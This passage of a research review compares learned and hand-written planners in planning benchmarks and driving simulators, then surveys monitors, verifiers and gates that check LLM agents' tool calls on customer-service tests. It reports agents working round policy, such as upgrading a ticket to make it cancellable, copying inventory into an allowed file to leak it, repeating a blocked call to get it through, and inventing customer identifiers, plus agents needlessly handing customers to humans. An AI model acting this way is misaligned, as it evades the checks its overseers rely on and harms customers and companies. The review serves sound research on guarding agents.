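With normal names, the order reversed and Gemini 3.1 Pro led narrowly, though not in every domain. It won easily where solutions repeat a pattern, solving 44 of 45 tasks in a sandwich-making domain to Scorpion Maidu's 23. But Scorpion Maidu solved 31 planetary rover tasks to Gemini's 16, and all 45 lift-scheduling tasks to Gemini's 36. Choosing the best classical planner for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, and choosing the best language model for each would have solved 247.

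With random names, the best planner stayed ahead by three tasks. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised a familiar puzzle despite the changed names, so it may have been drawing on examples from training. But memory can't account for most of its success, because it lost only seven tasks in total in the four domains it never recognised.

*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports a more lopsided result. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in each of two domains, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved 13 in one and 7 in the other, and OPTIC, another classical planner, solved 22 and 31. The experimenters chose large problems to strain the classical planners and stopped them after 300 seconds, a sixth of the time that Corrêa and colleagues allowed. The result shows that a language model now clearly wins on some problems, but not how common those problems are.

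Classical planners still typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models need clusters of specialised chips and orders of magnitude more energy. Some classical planners can also guarantee the shortest possible plan, which no language model can do. Corrêa and colleagues did not require the shortest plan from any system.

A language model can present an invalid plan as if it were valid, so Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL, a conventional program that checks each step against the formal description of the task. They counted only the plans that passed. VAL gave the models no guidance on how to plan and needed no planning ability of its own. In effect, the winning system was a learned planner combined with a trusted checker, and anyone who deployed such a planner would have good reason to keep the checker.

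### The rule-based winner of the 2023 nuPlan challenge

nuPlan is a driving simulator based on about 1,300 hours of recorded traffic in four cities. A planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds at a time and scores up to 100 for safety, progress and comfort, with a score of zero for most collisions that are its fault. The other cars either repeat their recorded movements or react to what the planner does.

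Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that a rule more than twenty years old beat every learned planner they tested in this simulator. The Intelligent Driver Model follows the centre of the lane and sets the car's acceleration from its speed *v*, its target speed *v₀*, the gap to the car in front *g* and a safety margin *g₀*:

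acceleration = *a* × (1 − (*v*/*v₀*)⁴ − (*g₀*/*g*)²)

Here *a* is the maximum acceleration, and the exponent 4 is a typical value that engineers can adjust. Suppose *a* is 1 m/s² and the car is doing 10 m/s with a target of 15. If the gap is twice the margin, the bracket is 1 − 0.20 − 0.25, and the car speeds up at 0.55 m/s². If the gap shrinks to half the margin, the last term grows to 4 and the car brakes at 3.2 m/s².

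Dauner and colleagues built a stronger planner, PDM-Closed, on top of this rule. It generates 15 candidate trajectories from five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulates each one, and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If the best one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes. The version that won the 2023 challenge against 24 other teams also had a learned component, because a third of the marks were for predicting where a human driver would go. But that component changed only the part of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car's controller ignored. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the official account of the challenge, lists overall scores of 0.895 for the winner and 0.875 for the runner-up, a learned planner with an optimiser.

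Researchers have tested later planners on the same 1,118 scenarios, known as Val14. The figures below come from Dauner and colleagues and from three later works, all from 2026: *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues), *CarPLAN*, and *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look).

| Planner | Type | Traffic repeats its recording | Traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN (best learned planner in the 2023 tests) | learned | 73 | 72 |
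| Intelligent Driver Model | rules | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| PDM-Closed (2023) | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL (2025) | learned | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW (2025) | learned | – | 93.8 |
| CarPLAN (2026) | learned | 91.4 | 84.6 |
| Mosaic (2026) | both | 95.6 | 94.2 |

GIGAFLOW overtook PDM-Closed in reactive traffic in 2025. It learned entirely by driving against copies of itself in simulation, without using nuPlan's recordings, which fits Sutton's argument well. CarPLAN, published a year later, was still well behind PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. Systems that mix learned and hand-written parts have the highest scores.

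The test conditions favored PDM-Closed somewhat. The simulator gives it the exact location of everything, and PDM-Closed's scoring formula closely resembles nuPlan's own. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that Val14 consists mostly of basic driving. A harder set, Test14-hard, is biased against PDM-Closed because its creators chose the scenarios on which PDM-Closed did worst. On that set, the hand-written planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) beat PDM-Closed by 5.3 points in reactive traffic, mainly because it could change lanes and work out a new route. PDM-Closed lacked both features, which explains part of what looked like a limit of hand-written driving.

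Hand-written planners have also done well in unusual driving situations. *Dash2Sim* (2026) turned dashcam videos of rare situations, including road works, into simulations. The hand-written planner PDM-Closed beat every purely learned planner by 20 to 35 points, and a learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism did best. These results suggest that unusual cases do not always favour learning. However, PDM-Closed achieved its safety by driving very conservatively, and following the centre of the lane hurt its performance in work zones.

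### Taking the safety check out of a hybrid planner

Le Large and colleagues measured what each part of *Mosaic* contributes. Mosaic runs PDM-Closed beside FlowDrive, a mostly learned planner. Each proposes a trajectory, and a shared check rejects any trajectory predicted to cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. A scoring rule then picks the best trajectory that passes. If neither passes, the car makes an emergency stop, as in a Simplex design.

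With the check, *Mosaic* had 16 at-fault collisions in the 1,118 reactive scenarios. Without it, collisions rose to 40 and the overall score fell from 94.2 to 92.8. Using only one planner with the same check led to 15 or 17 collisions, depending on the planner, so the second planner improved the driving but not the safety. Both planners' proposals failed the check in only 0.12% of time steps, so the emergency stop rarely interfered.

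Ten of the 16 remaining collisions came from faults in the benchmark that no planner could have avoided, such as scenarios that begin with a crash already under way. Four others came from poor perception or from the check's assumption that other cars keep a constant speed and direction. The check is simple and has not been proved correct, but it shows that a filter can raise both safety and task success. A proof of the filter's code wouldn't have prevented those four crashes.

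### Replacing the planner inside a learned driving model

The planners in nuPlan receive perfect information, which real cars don't have. Look's November 2026 experiment removes that advantage. It uses UniAD, a learned model from 2023 that turns camera images into a map of nearby objects and road, then plans a path. Look left UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its planner with each of 16 textbook planners in turn. Look tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images, without tuning any of them for it.

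Nine of the 16 scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. Its gain was largest when a stationary car blocked the way, where the textbook planner hit the car in 13 of 80 scenarios and UniAD's planner hit it in 31. All 16 had fewer collisions per simulation step, but only the best two also completed more of the route. The others drove more slowly and completed less of it, so their lower collision rate may partly reflect covering less road in each step.

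The best textbook planner did no better than UniAD when another car steered straight at them. The planner relied on forecasts from UniAD's perception, which didn't predict the swerve, so it got hit even though it reasoned correctly from those forecasts. A BDI agent with a false belief about an approval fails in the same way.

The learned planner in this comparison is three years old, which weakens the result. A newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, ahead of the best textbook planner, though WA-JEPA also has its own perception system. Hand-written planning remains a good baseline, but the experiment doesn't show that it beats the best current learned planning.

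### What the companies put on the road

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies much more on learning than it used to. It once used many specialised components, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to read traffic lights. In August 2026, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, it said that design was impossible to maintain at scale and that it now uses fewer, larger models. Its reasoning was similar to Sutton's, in that it preferred data to brittle human assumptions.

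But Waymo kept a separate onboard layer that checks every trajectory the main system proposes against hard physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. The layer enforces explicit rules using machinery that is at least partly learned. Waymo calls it AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning, among other techniques. It is not a hand-written rule set of the kind a model checker explores, and Waymo describes no mathematical proof.

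The layer may also depend partly on the model it checks. According to an earlier Waymo post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the same foundation model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them, and the software on the cars has the same structure. If the model fails to detect a barrier, both the plan and the check might miss it. A payments filter that gets its information from the language model has the same weakness.

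NVIDIA sells carmakers a system that combines an end-to-end model, which learns to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions, with a conventional, safety-certified stack for perception and planning. Its first version in a Mercedes-Benz still requires human supervision. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi rely more on end-to-end networks. Waymo told Axios that it had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they didn't meet its safety standard at its operating scale.

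Each company has a stake in this argument. If regulators adopt Waymo's standards, its rivals will have to match more than 15 years of testing. NVIDIA profits if carmakers think they need both learned and hand-written systems, along with the chips to run them. The end-to-end companies need investors and customers to believe that better models can replace much of Waymo's preparation.

There is less public evidence on safety. Waymo said in its earlier post that, after well over 100 million driverless miles, its rate of serious-injury crashes was less than a tenth of the rate for human drivers. The post didn't explain how Waymo made the comparison. Axios gives no crash rates for Tesla, Wayve or Waabi, and NVIDIA's product description includes none for its system.

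A car can also drive badly without crashing. For example, a check for collisions and physical limits could approve a trajectory through a freeway lane that is closed for roadworks but physically clear. Blocking that trajectory would require a rule against entering closed lanes and a perception system that recognises them.

Waymo's crash figure doesn't measure how much the validation layer contributes, because it compares a whole Waymo car with a human driver. The car also has lidar, radar and detailed maps, and Waymo chooses where it operates. To isolate the layer, Waymo would have to drive the same cars without it, which it could do only in simulation. It could also publish how often the layer overrules the main system and what would probably have happened otherwise, but neither of its two posts gives such a count. *Mosaic*'s 16 collisions against 40 are better evidence on this question,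 even though they come from a simulator and a much simpler check.

### Decisions and limits are different tests

In all four fields, the main job of the hand-written part that competed with learning was to decide what to do. Agentless fixed the order of the work, AutoAscend chose the next strategy, the classical planners searched for a plan, and PDM-Closed picked a trajectory. The coding and planning results are evidence against expecting a plan library to match learned agents at open-ended work. Agentless lost its 2024 lead within about two years, and classical planners went from facing no real competition to losing narrowly in about the same time.

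A rule such as "never pay without approval" has a different purpose, and most of these contests couldn't have rewarded an agent for following it. SWE-bench counts a task as solved if the tests pass, regardless of what else the agent did. NetHack's scores measure points or progress. nuPlan penalizes collisions, so it comes closest of the four to testing whether a system follows rules, and its leading planner has an explicit safety check.

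None of the competing systems came with a proof that its decisions would always meet a specification, so the four records provide almost no direct evidence about verified envelopes. They do provide indirect evidence about checks in general. VAL stayed useful as planners went from solving zero tasks to solving 245, because recognising a valid plan takes far less skill than finding one. *Mosaic*'s check prevented most of the avoidable collisions of two planners that were already good. Both checks had unusually clear criteria, since VAL tested plans against a complete formal description and *Mosaic* tested whether two vehicles would overlap. A payments filter has an almost equally clear criterion, but a check on whether an agent's email is misleading or its database edit is unwise would not have one.

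## What checking every action does to task success and cost

When a filter blocks a forbidden payment, the agent may find a permitted way to handle the invoice, give up, or keep proposing the same payment. The filter's effect on task success and cost depends largely on which of these the agent does. Since 2025, several groups have measured this effect in language-model agents, mostly with two related tests, τ-bench and τ²-bench.

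In these tests, the agent does customer service for an airline or a shop, and the newer test adds a phone company. Another language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Some tasks require a change, such as booking a new flight, while others require the agent to refuse a request that the policy forbids. Many of the airline tools carry out any well-formed request, so an agent can cancel a ticket against the policy and see no error message. It can also reach the right final state while breaking a rule, for example by skipping the identity check. Several studies therefore report conformant success, the share of tasks that an agent completes without breaking any rule.

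### How Soteria proves and follows a plan

The fullest test of a verified layer so far is *Soteria*, whose system proves a plan correct before the agent touches any tool and then checks each tool call as well. A language model drafts the formal rules from the policy document, and people correct them. This took a few hours per test and produced 24 rules for the airline and 33 for the shop. One airline rule concerns cancellations:

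∀c: cancel(r). ∃c′: no_flown(r). (c′ before c) ∧ (result of c′ = true)

Every call that cancels a reservation must come after a call that checked the same reservation and found that the passenger had not yet flown any part of it.

When a customer asks for something, the model writes a plan in the form of a guarded transition system. This is a flowchart in which each arrow can carry a tool call, and conditions called guards decide which arrow to take. A plan for cancelling a reservation might run as follows:

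1. Look up the reservation.
2. Work out how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel it. Otherwise, tell the customer that the policy doesn't allow it.

Dafny, an automated program verifier, then tries to prove that every tool call meets that tool's input conditions, that at least one guard is true at each state so the plan never gets stuck, and that every path through the flowchart satisfies every rule. To check the rules, it keeps an imaginary log of the calls along each path and tests the rules against the log wherever a path ends. The plan above fails because one path contains a cancellation and no flown check. The system sends the error back to the model, which can revise the plan up to eight times. If no version passes completely, the agent uses the best partly verified one.

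The model can build new plans using a library of sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling or refunding, which the system has already verified. A plan uses a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier relies on a short description of what the sub-plan requires and guarantees. The library resembles a BDI agent's, except that a language model combines the sub-plans anew for each request.

During the conversation, the model still chooses every action. It receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. For example, once a lookup shows that the booking is 26 hours old, the branch leading to cancellation disappears. A runtime monitor checks each proposed call together with the past calls and blocks it if the resulting sequence would break a rule. The model then receives the reason and can find the next permitted step in the plan. Blocking can't enforce rules that require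 a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. The verifier therefore checks that every path includes the later step, and the system checks at the end for required steps that weren't completed.

### Results on 207 tasks

*Soteria* covers 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a test of long computer jobs such as editing documents. It compares the system with an unguarded agent and with three other guards, on four models. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of them, are:

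| Test | Unguarded, completed | Unguarded, conformant success | Best baseline, conformant success | Soteria, conformant success | Cost per task, unguarded | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.318 | $0.796 |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.370 | $0.640 |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.972 | $0.431 |

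Conformance was 100% for all four models on all three tests, while no baseline got above 93%. Conformant success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best baseline's in every case.

The monitor blocks exactly what the score counts as a violation, so the perfect conformance is less impressive than it looks. The experimenters also corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the rules aren't fully independent of the runs they're used to evaluate.

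One unguarded run shows what such rules can miss. GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a ticket to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. *Soteria* treats the upgrade as a workaround the policy doesn't permit. Its monitor would have stopped this run, but only because the agent skipped the check for flown flights. None of the 24 airline rules forbids the upgrade, and the eligibility rule accepts any reservation that a lookup shows as business class. An agent that checked for flown flights and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade could cancel the ticket the same way and still count as conformant.

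Most of the large retail gain seems to come from Opus no longer hesitating to make changes. Without a plan, it made the necessary change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it handed the customer to a human. In one of these, it made 11 lookups and had everything it needed to exchange an item, but still handed the customer over. With a plan, it always made the change. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, which may explain some of the hesitation.

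*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports 80.0% success for an unguarded GPT 5.4 on the same number of retail tasks, far above Opus's 53.5%. Adding the paper's guidance system raised that to only 80.9%. The models and set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the 44-point retail gain would disappear with an agent that hesitates less.

Toolathlon is the benchmark where Soteria reduced task success. Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks unguarded and 18.6% with Soteria, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. GPT-5.4-mini stayed level and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better, though with 43 tasks a difference of two points is a single task. Whether the protection is worth the drop depends on what the rules are for. Many Toolathlon rules are about procedure, such as listing the directory before writing a file and reading the file back afterwards. Breaking one may do no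 harm, so someone who only wants the finished document could reasonably prefer the unguarded agent.

### What the plan, the proof and the monitor each add

The experimenters also added the system's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, using two of the smaller models. The first row below comes from the main results.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini, completed | GPT-5.4-mini, conformant success | Gemini 3 Flash, completed | Gemini 3 Flash, conformant success |
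|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan, no guard | 48% | 34% | 52% | 28% |
| Unverified plan | 54% | 44% | 58% | 32% |
| Plan with proof | 56% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Plan with proof and sub-plans | 54% | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| Full system, with monitor | 60% | 60% | 62% | 62% |

The monitor contributes most to conformant success. It also did not reduce completion, as Gemini finished 62% of the tasks with and without it. An agent that already has a plan apparently loses little when the monitor blocks a wrong step.

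Proving the plan correct added two points for one model and none for the other. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the model can ignore a verified plan as easily as an unverified one. The results don't include a monitor with an unverified plan, so they don't show whether the proof is worth having once a monitor is in place. They are good evidence that plans and monitors help, but weak evidence that proof does.

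Sub-plans mattered mainly because they made the proof feasible. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the allowed attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The plans that failed without sub-plans tended to need a redesign instead of a small repair.

A repeat of the airline test gives another reason for caution, because Soteria did not clearly beat AgentSpec, a much simpler rule-based monitor, on conformant success. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. However, AgentSpec let through about four violations per run of 50 tasks, so Soteria kept its advantage in conformance.

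### A high interception rate with almost no safe success

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from 2,970 τ-bench conversations with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the guarded version, the same model filled three roles under different prompts: a planner, an actor that proposed each action, and a verifier that rejected any proposal that seemed to break the policy. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but conformant success stayed below 5% in most settings, and each conversation used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

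It is tempting to conclude that blocking ruined the agents' success. But their conformant success was close to zero before anybody added a verifier:

| Model and test | Completed, unguarded | Completed, with verifier | Conformant success, unguarded | Conformant success, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
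| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

This study's figures show that a verifier failed to improve two weak agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, an August 2026 survey, cites the study for the claim that enforcement *reduces* safe success, but the figures show no such reduction.

The main reason was that the models invented identifiers. GPT-OSS-20B used made-up or unsupported ones in 93.7% of its retail conversations. In one, the customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345. The tool accepted the name, and the task counted as complete. The 93.7% figure is hard to reconcile with a 94% interception rate unless the verifier failed to recognise most invented identifiers as violations.

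Sah and colleagues suggest replacing the verifier's judgement here with a program that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't retrieved through an earlier tool call. A formal layer would need such a rule too. Soteria's retail authentication rules require only that the agent has looked up a customer by email or by name and postcode, so looking up John Doe satisfies them.

The study provides little evidence about formal layers, because its verifier was a small model that judged each proposal. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the third went through anyway. This happened in only 28 conversations, and counting them all as failures changed just one of the success rates, by 0.3 points.

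The study also doesn't show that a rejection usually causes an agent to fail. Agents completed the task in 18.7% of conversations in which the verifier rejected something, compared with 21.3% of those without any rejection or tool error. The completion rate dropped sharply, to 7.7%, only when a conversation had both a rejection and a tool error.

### When a plain block raises success

Blocking an action can also help an agent complete its task. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that in 78% of a small model's failures on the airline tasks, the database was wrong and no tool had reported an error. They wrote four short programs, called gates, that each compare a proposed change with the database and one policy rule. If a gate rejects the change, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. The gates use no language model, and nobody proved them correct.

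With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A second set of 750 runs showed almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent got right in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Nearly all the improvement came on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked an action, as one would expect if the gates caused it.

A forbidden cancellation breaks the policy and also fails the task, because it leaves the final database wrong. If the right outcome was to refuse, blocking the cancellation may be all the agent needs to succeed. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation. The gated agents solved it 16 times out of 16 because the gate checks the database. Agents without gates tended to believe the customer and solved it at most once in 16 attempts.

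A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. The result has not been replicated, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the true gain could be very small. It does show that a stronger model still attempted forbidden changes.

Gates help less where the tools already enforce the policy. The retail tools return an error for many forbidden requests. On eight retail tasks, the gates lowered success from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because of a programming mistake in a gate. Agents also don't always recover after a gate blocks an action. On one airline task, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five times.

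### Why the agent needs a next step

A plain block helped GPT-4o-mini, but an agent with a plan did much better in *Soteria*. The clearest explanation comes from Kang and colleagues, who tested several kinds of guard around the same model, GPT 5.4, on the same 50 airline tasks, and separated the tasks where the agent should refuse from those where it should make a change.

| Guard | What it does | All tasks | Should refuse | Should make a change |
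|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.0% | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard | code blocks forbidden calls | 57.5% | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard | a model blocks calls and explains what is missing | 71.0% | 100.0% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide | a model tracks the procedure and gives the next step | 77.5% | 97.9% | 58.7% |

ToolGuard's blocks made the agent better at refusing but halved its success at making permitted changes. Blocking an action is enough when the agent should refuse, but if the customer is entitled to a change and the agent attempts it the wrong way, the agent still has to find the right way by itself.

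This also helps explain why ToolGuard's result differs from those of the gates. GPT-4o-mini made forbidden changes so often that stopping them helped a lot. GPT 5.4 already handled 86.5% of the refusals correctly, so blocking calls could add little there and could do considerable harm on other tasks. The rules' accuracy probably matters too, since the gate that produced most of GPT-4o-mini's gain never blocked a call it should have allowed.

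The evidence is stronger on the phone-company tasks, which involve long troubleshooting procedures in which the agent diagnoses a fault, tells the customer what to try and checks the result. Many of these steps don't change the database, so a filter on database changes has nothing to inspect until the agent has made a mistake. Tracking the procedure raised success from 38.4% to 86.6%, while PolicyGuard reached 40.6%.

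When Kang and colleagues put the whole flowchart in the agent's instructions and removed the external tracker, the share of retail tasks it solved four times out of four fell from 57.5% to 35.0%. With the tracker, it was 72.5%. As with Rodionov's restart script, the agent seems to have needed something outside it to apply the instructions at the right moment. However, PolicyGuide offers no guarantee, because a language model does the tracking and an agent can get a blocked call through by immediately repeating it.

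### Explaining a refusal or repairing the call

Researchers have tried several ways to help an agent after a proof-based guard blocks it. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved that their filter allows a call only if it satisfies the policy's formal meaning. They compared a bare refusal with one that names the broken rule and adds a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

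Across five Qwen models, success on τ²-bench was 72.7% without a guard, 68.9% with a proved guard that gave bare refusals, and 70.9% when its refusals included hints. Unguarded agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, and guarded agents carried out none. The 1.8-point drop with hints is small enough to be chance. Four of the five models did better with hints than with bare refusals, but the largest did worse (71.2% against 75.9%). That result is unexplained and may be noise, since each task ran only once per condition.

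The same guard reduced task success far more on DTap, a test of resistance to attacks. It cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Sankar and colleagues had allowed the agent to read records but not change them. Task success stayed the same in the phone-company part of the test, where ordinary tasks require no changes, so the loss came from the permissions they chose.

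Lean can also try to repair a call without the model's help. If an account has spent 60 of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70, Lean can search for a smaller amount, find 40 and prove that the policy allows it. This only makes sense when a smaller amount still serves the user's purpose. The search found a permitted alternative for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value, typically in two milliseconds. It hasn't yet run inside a live agent.

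*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that intervenes earlier, checking tool calls while the model is still writing them. It translates rules about the order of actions into logic and uses an automated solver to check each call against them. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model write a different one. Commercial models don't expose enough of their internal probabilities for this, so with them Agent-C rejects the finished call and asks again.

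Agent-C reached 100% conformance with every model, and conformant success rose as well:

| Model and test | Conformance, unguarded | Conformant success, unguarded | Conformant success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

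On the airline tasks, 30% of Sonnet's unguarded runs broke a rule, but removing every violation raised the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points. Most of the rule-breaking runs evidently became harmless failures. Preventing the harm is still worthwhile, especially if customers are hostile. In 17 retail tasks that Kamath and colleagues designed to provoke harm, Sonnet took the harmful action in 29% of cases when unguarded and in none with Agent-C.

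Weaker models gained much more. Conformant success on retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3% with Qwen3-32B. With a smaller Qwen model, going back to rewrite a call worked better than rejecting it and asking again (42.1% versus 36.5%). This fits the pattern that agents do better the more help they get after a wrong step.

CaMeL defends against prompt injection by planning first. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one language model writes the plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, and has no access to tools. A conventional program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call. If a forged invoice contains a new bank account number, the program records the invoice as the number's source, and a policy can stop the agent from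 paying into that account.

CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks in AgentDojo, a test built for such attacks, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. "Comparable" could cover a loss of several points, so this is weaker evidence about lost performance than the measured results above. The design is attractive for invoices because the attacker's text never reaches the model that decides what to do.

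### How the methods compare

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews 38 studies and compares four ways of checking an agent:

| Method | Main strength | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis of a workflow | covers every possible run before deployment | needs a fixed, finite workflow |
| Model checking of a plan | handles complex rules about order and time | becomes infeasible as plans get longer |
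| Runtime monitoring | works with plans the agent makes up as it goes | can't assess actions the agent hasn't proposed yet |
| A language model as judge | easy to set up | gives no guarantee |

The review rates runtime monitoring as the most mature approach, but finds no method that is sound, complete, scalable and faithful to what people meant, and that also keeps the agent useful. Its search for studies ended in May 2026, before *Soteria* appeared. *Soteria* answers part of the criticism by combining a check of the whole plan with a monitor.

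The survey also grades the evidence for nine central claims in the field. Seven get the lowest grade, including the claim that runtime enforcement can achieve full conformance. Most of them rest on one or two studies in narrow settings. The newer results are only somewhat stronger evidence, since nearly all use the same few customer-service tests.

AgentSpec shows how much results can depend on who runs the test. Each of its rules has a trigger (such as a proposed cancellation), a condition to check and an action to take if the check fails. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, its developers reported that it prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and every hazardous action by simulated robots. It did worse as a baseline in other groups' studies, with conformance of 46.5% to 93.0% in *Soteria* and 65% to 86% on ordinary tasks in a study by Kamath and colleagues.

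In both cases, the rival team translated the policy into AgentSpec's format, and it had less reason to perfect those rules than its own. Kamath and colleagues also point out that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to facts stored behind the tools, such as who owns an order. Even so, AgentSpec beat Agent-C once, on airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, with 38.7% conformant success against 35.8%.

### Where the extra cost comes from

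Checking a call against written rules adds almost no overhead. Reddy and colleagues' gates make no model calls, and Soteria's monitor only compares each call with the record of earlier ones. With GPT-5.4-mini, the monitor cut the typical step from about 2.5 seconds to 1, because the agent spent less time on unproductive sequences of calls.

Checking costs more because language models do extra work. Soteria writes a new plan after every customer message, and with Opus, planning cost $0.019 per turn and execution cost $0.010. Toolathlon tasks begin with a single request and need only one plan, which is why Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent there. Agent-C's solver and rewritten calls made tasks take 44% longer with Qwen3-32B (480 seconds, up from 333). In *The Verifier Tax*, much of the extra cost must have come from the planner, which ran on every turn, even when the verifier flagged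 nothing.

Cost per task is also a misleading measure if one system finishes far more tasks. Dividing Opus's cost per task by its conformant success gives the cost of each job done properly:

| Test | Unguarded | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | $0.61 | $0.90 |
| Retail | $0.80 | $0.71 |
| Toolathlon | $8.38 | $2.32 |

Only the airline tasks remain more expensive with Soteria, by $0.478 per task. Soteria also raises conformant success on these tasks by 36 points, so it pays for itself if a task that goes wrong costs the airline more than about $1.33. If the airline counted only completed tasks and ignored violations, the break-even point would be about $2, which is still less than the cost of a few minutes of a human agent's time.

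These figures leave out the labour of writing and checking the rules. That work takes only a few hours per policy, but that doesn't include the time spent finding rules that turn out to be wrong. One of Reddy and colleagues' gates, meant to enforce the baggage allowance, blocked the agent 42 times, and 40 of those blocks stopped a change it should have made. They discovered this because the benchmark supplies the correct sequence of actions for every task. An airline wouldn't have those sequences, so it would have to find the problem through customer complaints or by having someone read the blocked calls.

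## Whether high-stakes actions can be listed and specified in advance

The customer-service tests suited formal layers unusually well because each agent had a written policy and a short list of mostly single-purpose tools. Wherever a company uses a verified envelope, the dangerous actions must similarly be few enough to list, a monitor must recognise them before they take effect, and someone must be able to state in logic what makes them dangerous. All of these conditions are harder to meet when agents have broader powers.

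### A pay command and a shell

If the payments agent can move money only through one command, which takes the supplier, the amount and the invoice number as arguments, the list of dangerous actions has one entry.

The same agent is hard to monitor if it has a shell, a text interface for running programs. One command can delete a folder, send a file to another company or start a thousand-line script, and the command that starts the script shows only the script's name. A web browser is just as hard to monitor, because a click at the same spot on the screen may open a help page one minute and confirm a purchase the next.

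Identical commands can have different effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to upload a status report but not the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into the report's file, and then runs the same upload command again, which leaks the inventory. A filter that reads only the command has to allow both uploads or block both.

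A company could deny its agents a shell, but it would lose much of their usefulness. The coding agents that nearly solved SWE-bench Verified used only a shell, which let them run any program on the machine.

### How Tether checks effects instead of commands

Tether, the system Sistla and colleagues built, doesn't try to predict what a command will do. It runs the command in isolation and looks at what happened:

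1. The command runs in a disposable layer on top of the real files, so its changes don't reach them yet. A proxy holds any outgoing network request.
2. Tether records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a website.
3. It translates these into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload.
4. A monitor written in Lean checks the abstract actions against a policy. If the policy permits all of them, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

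The policy relies on labels that travel with the data. Every file is Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in order of strictness. Write σ(f) for the label of file f, and x ⊔ y for the stricter of two labels. The agent has a label too, T, which starts at Public. Then:

- copying f to g sets σ(g) to σ(f) ⊔ (label of g's folder);
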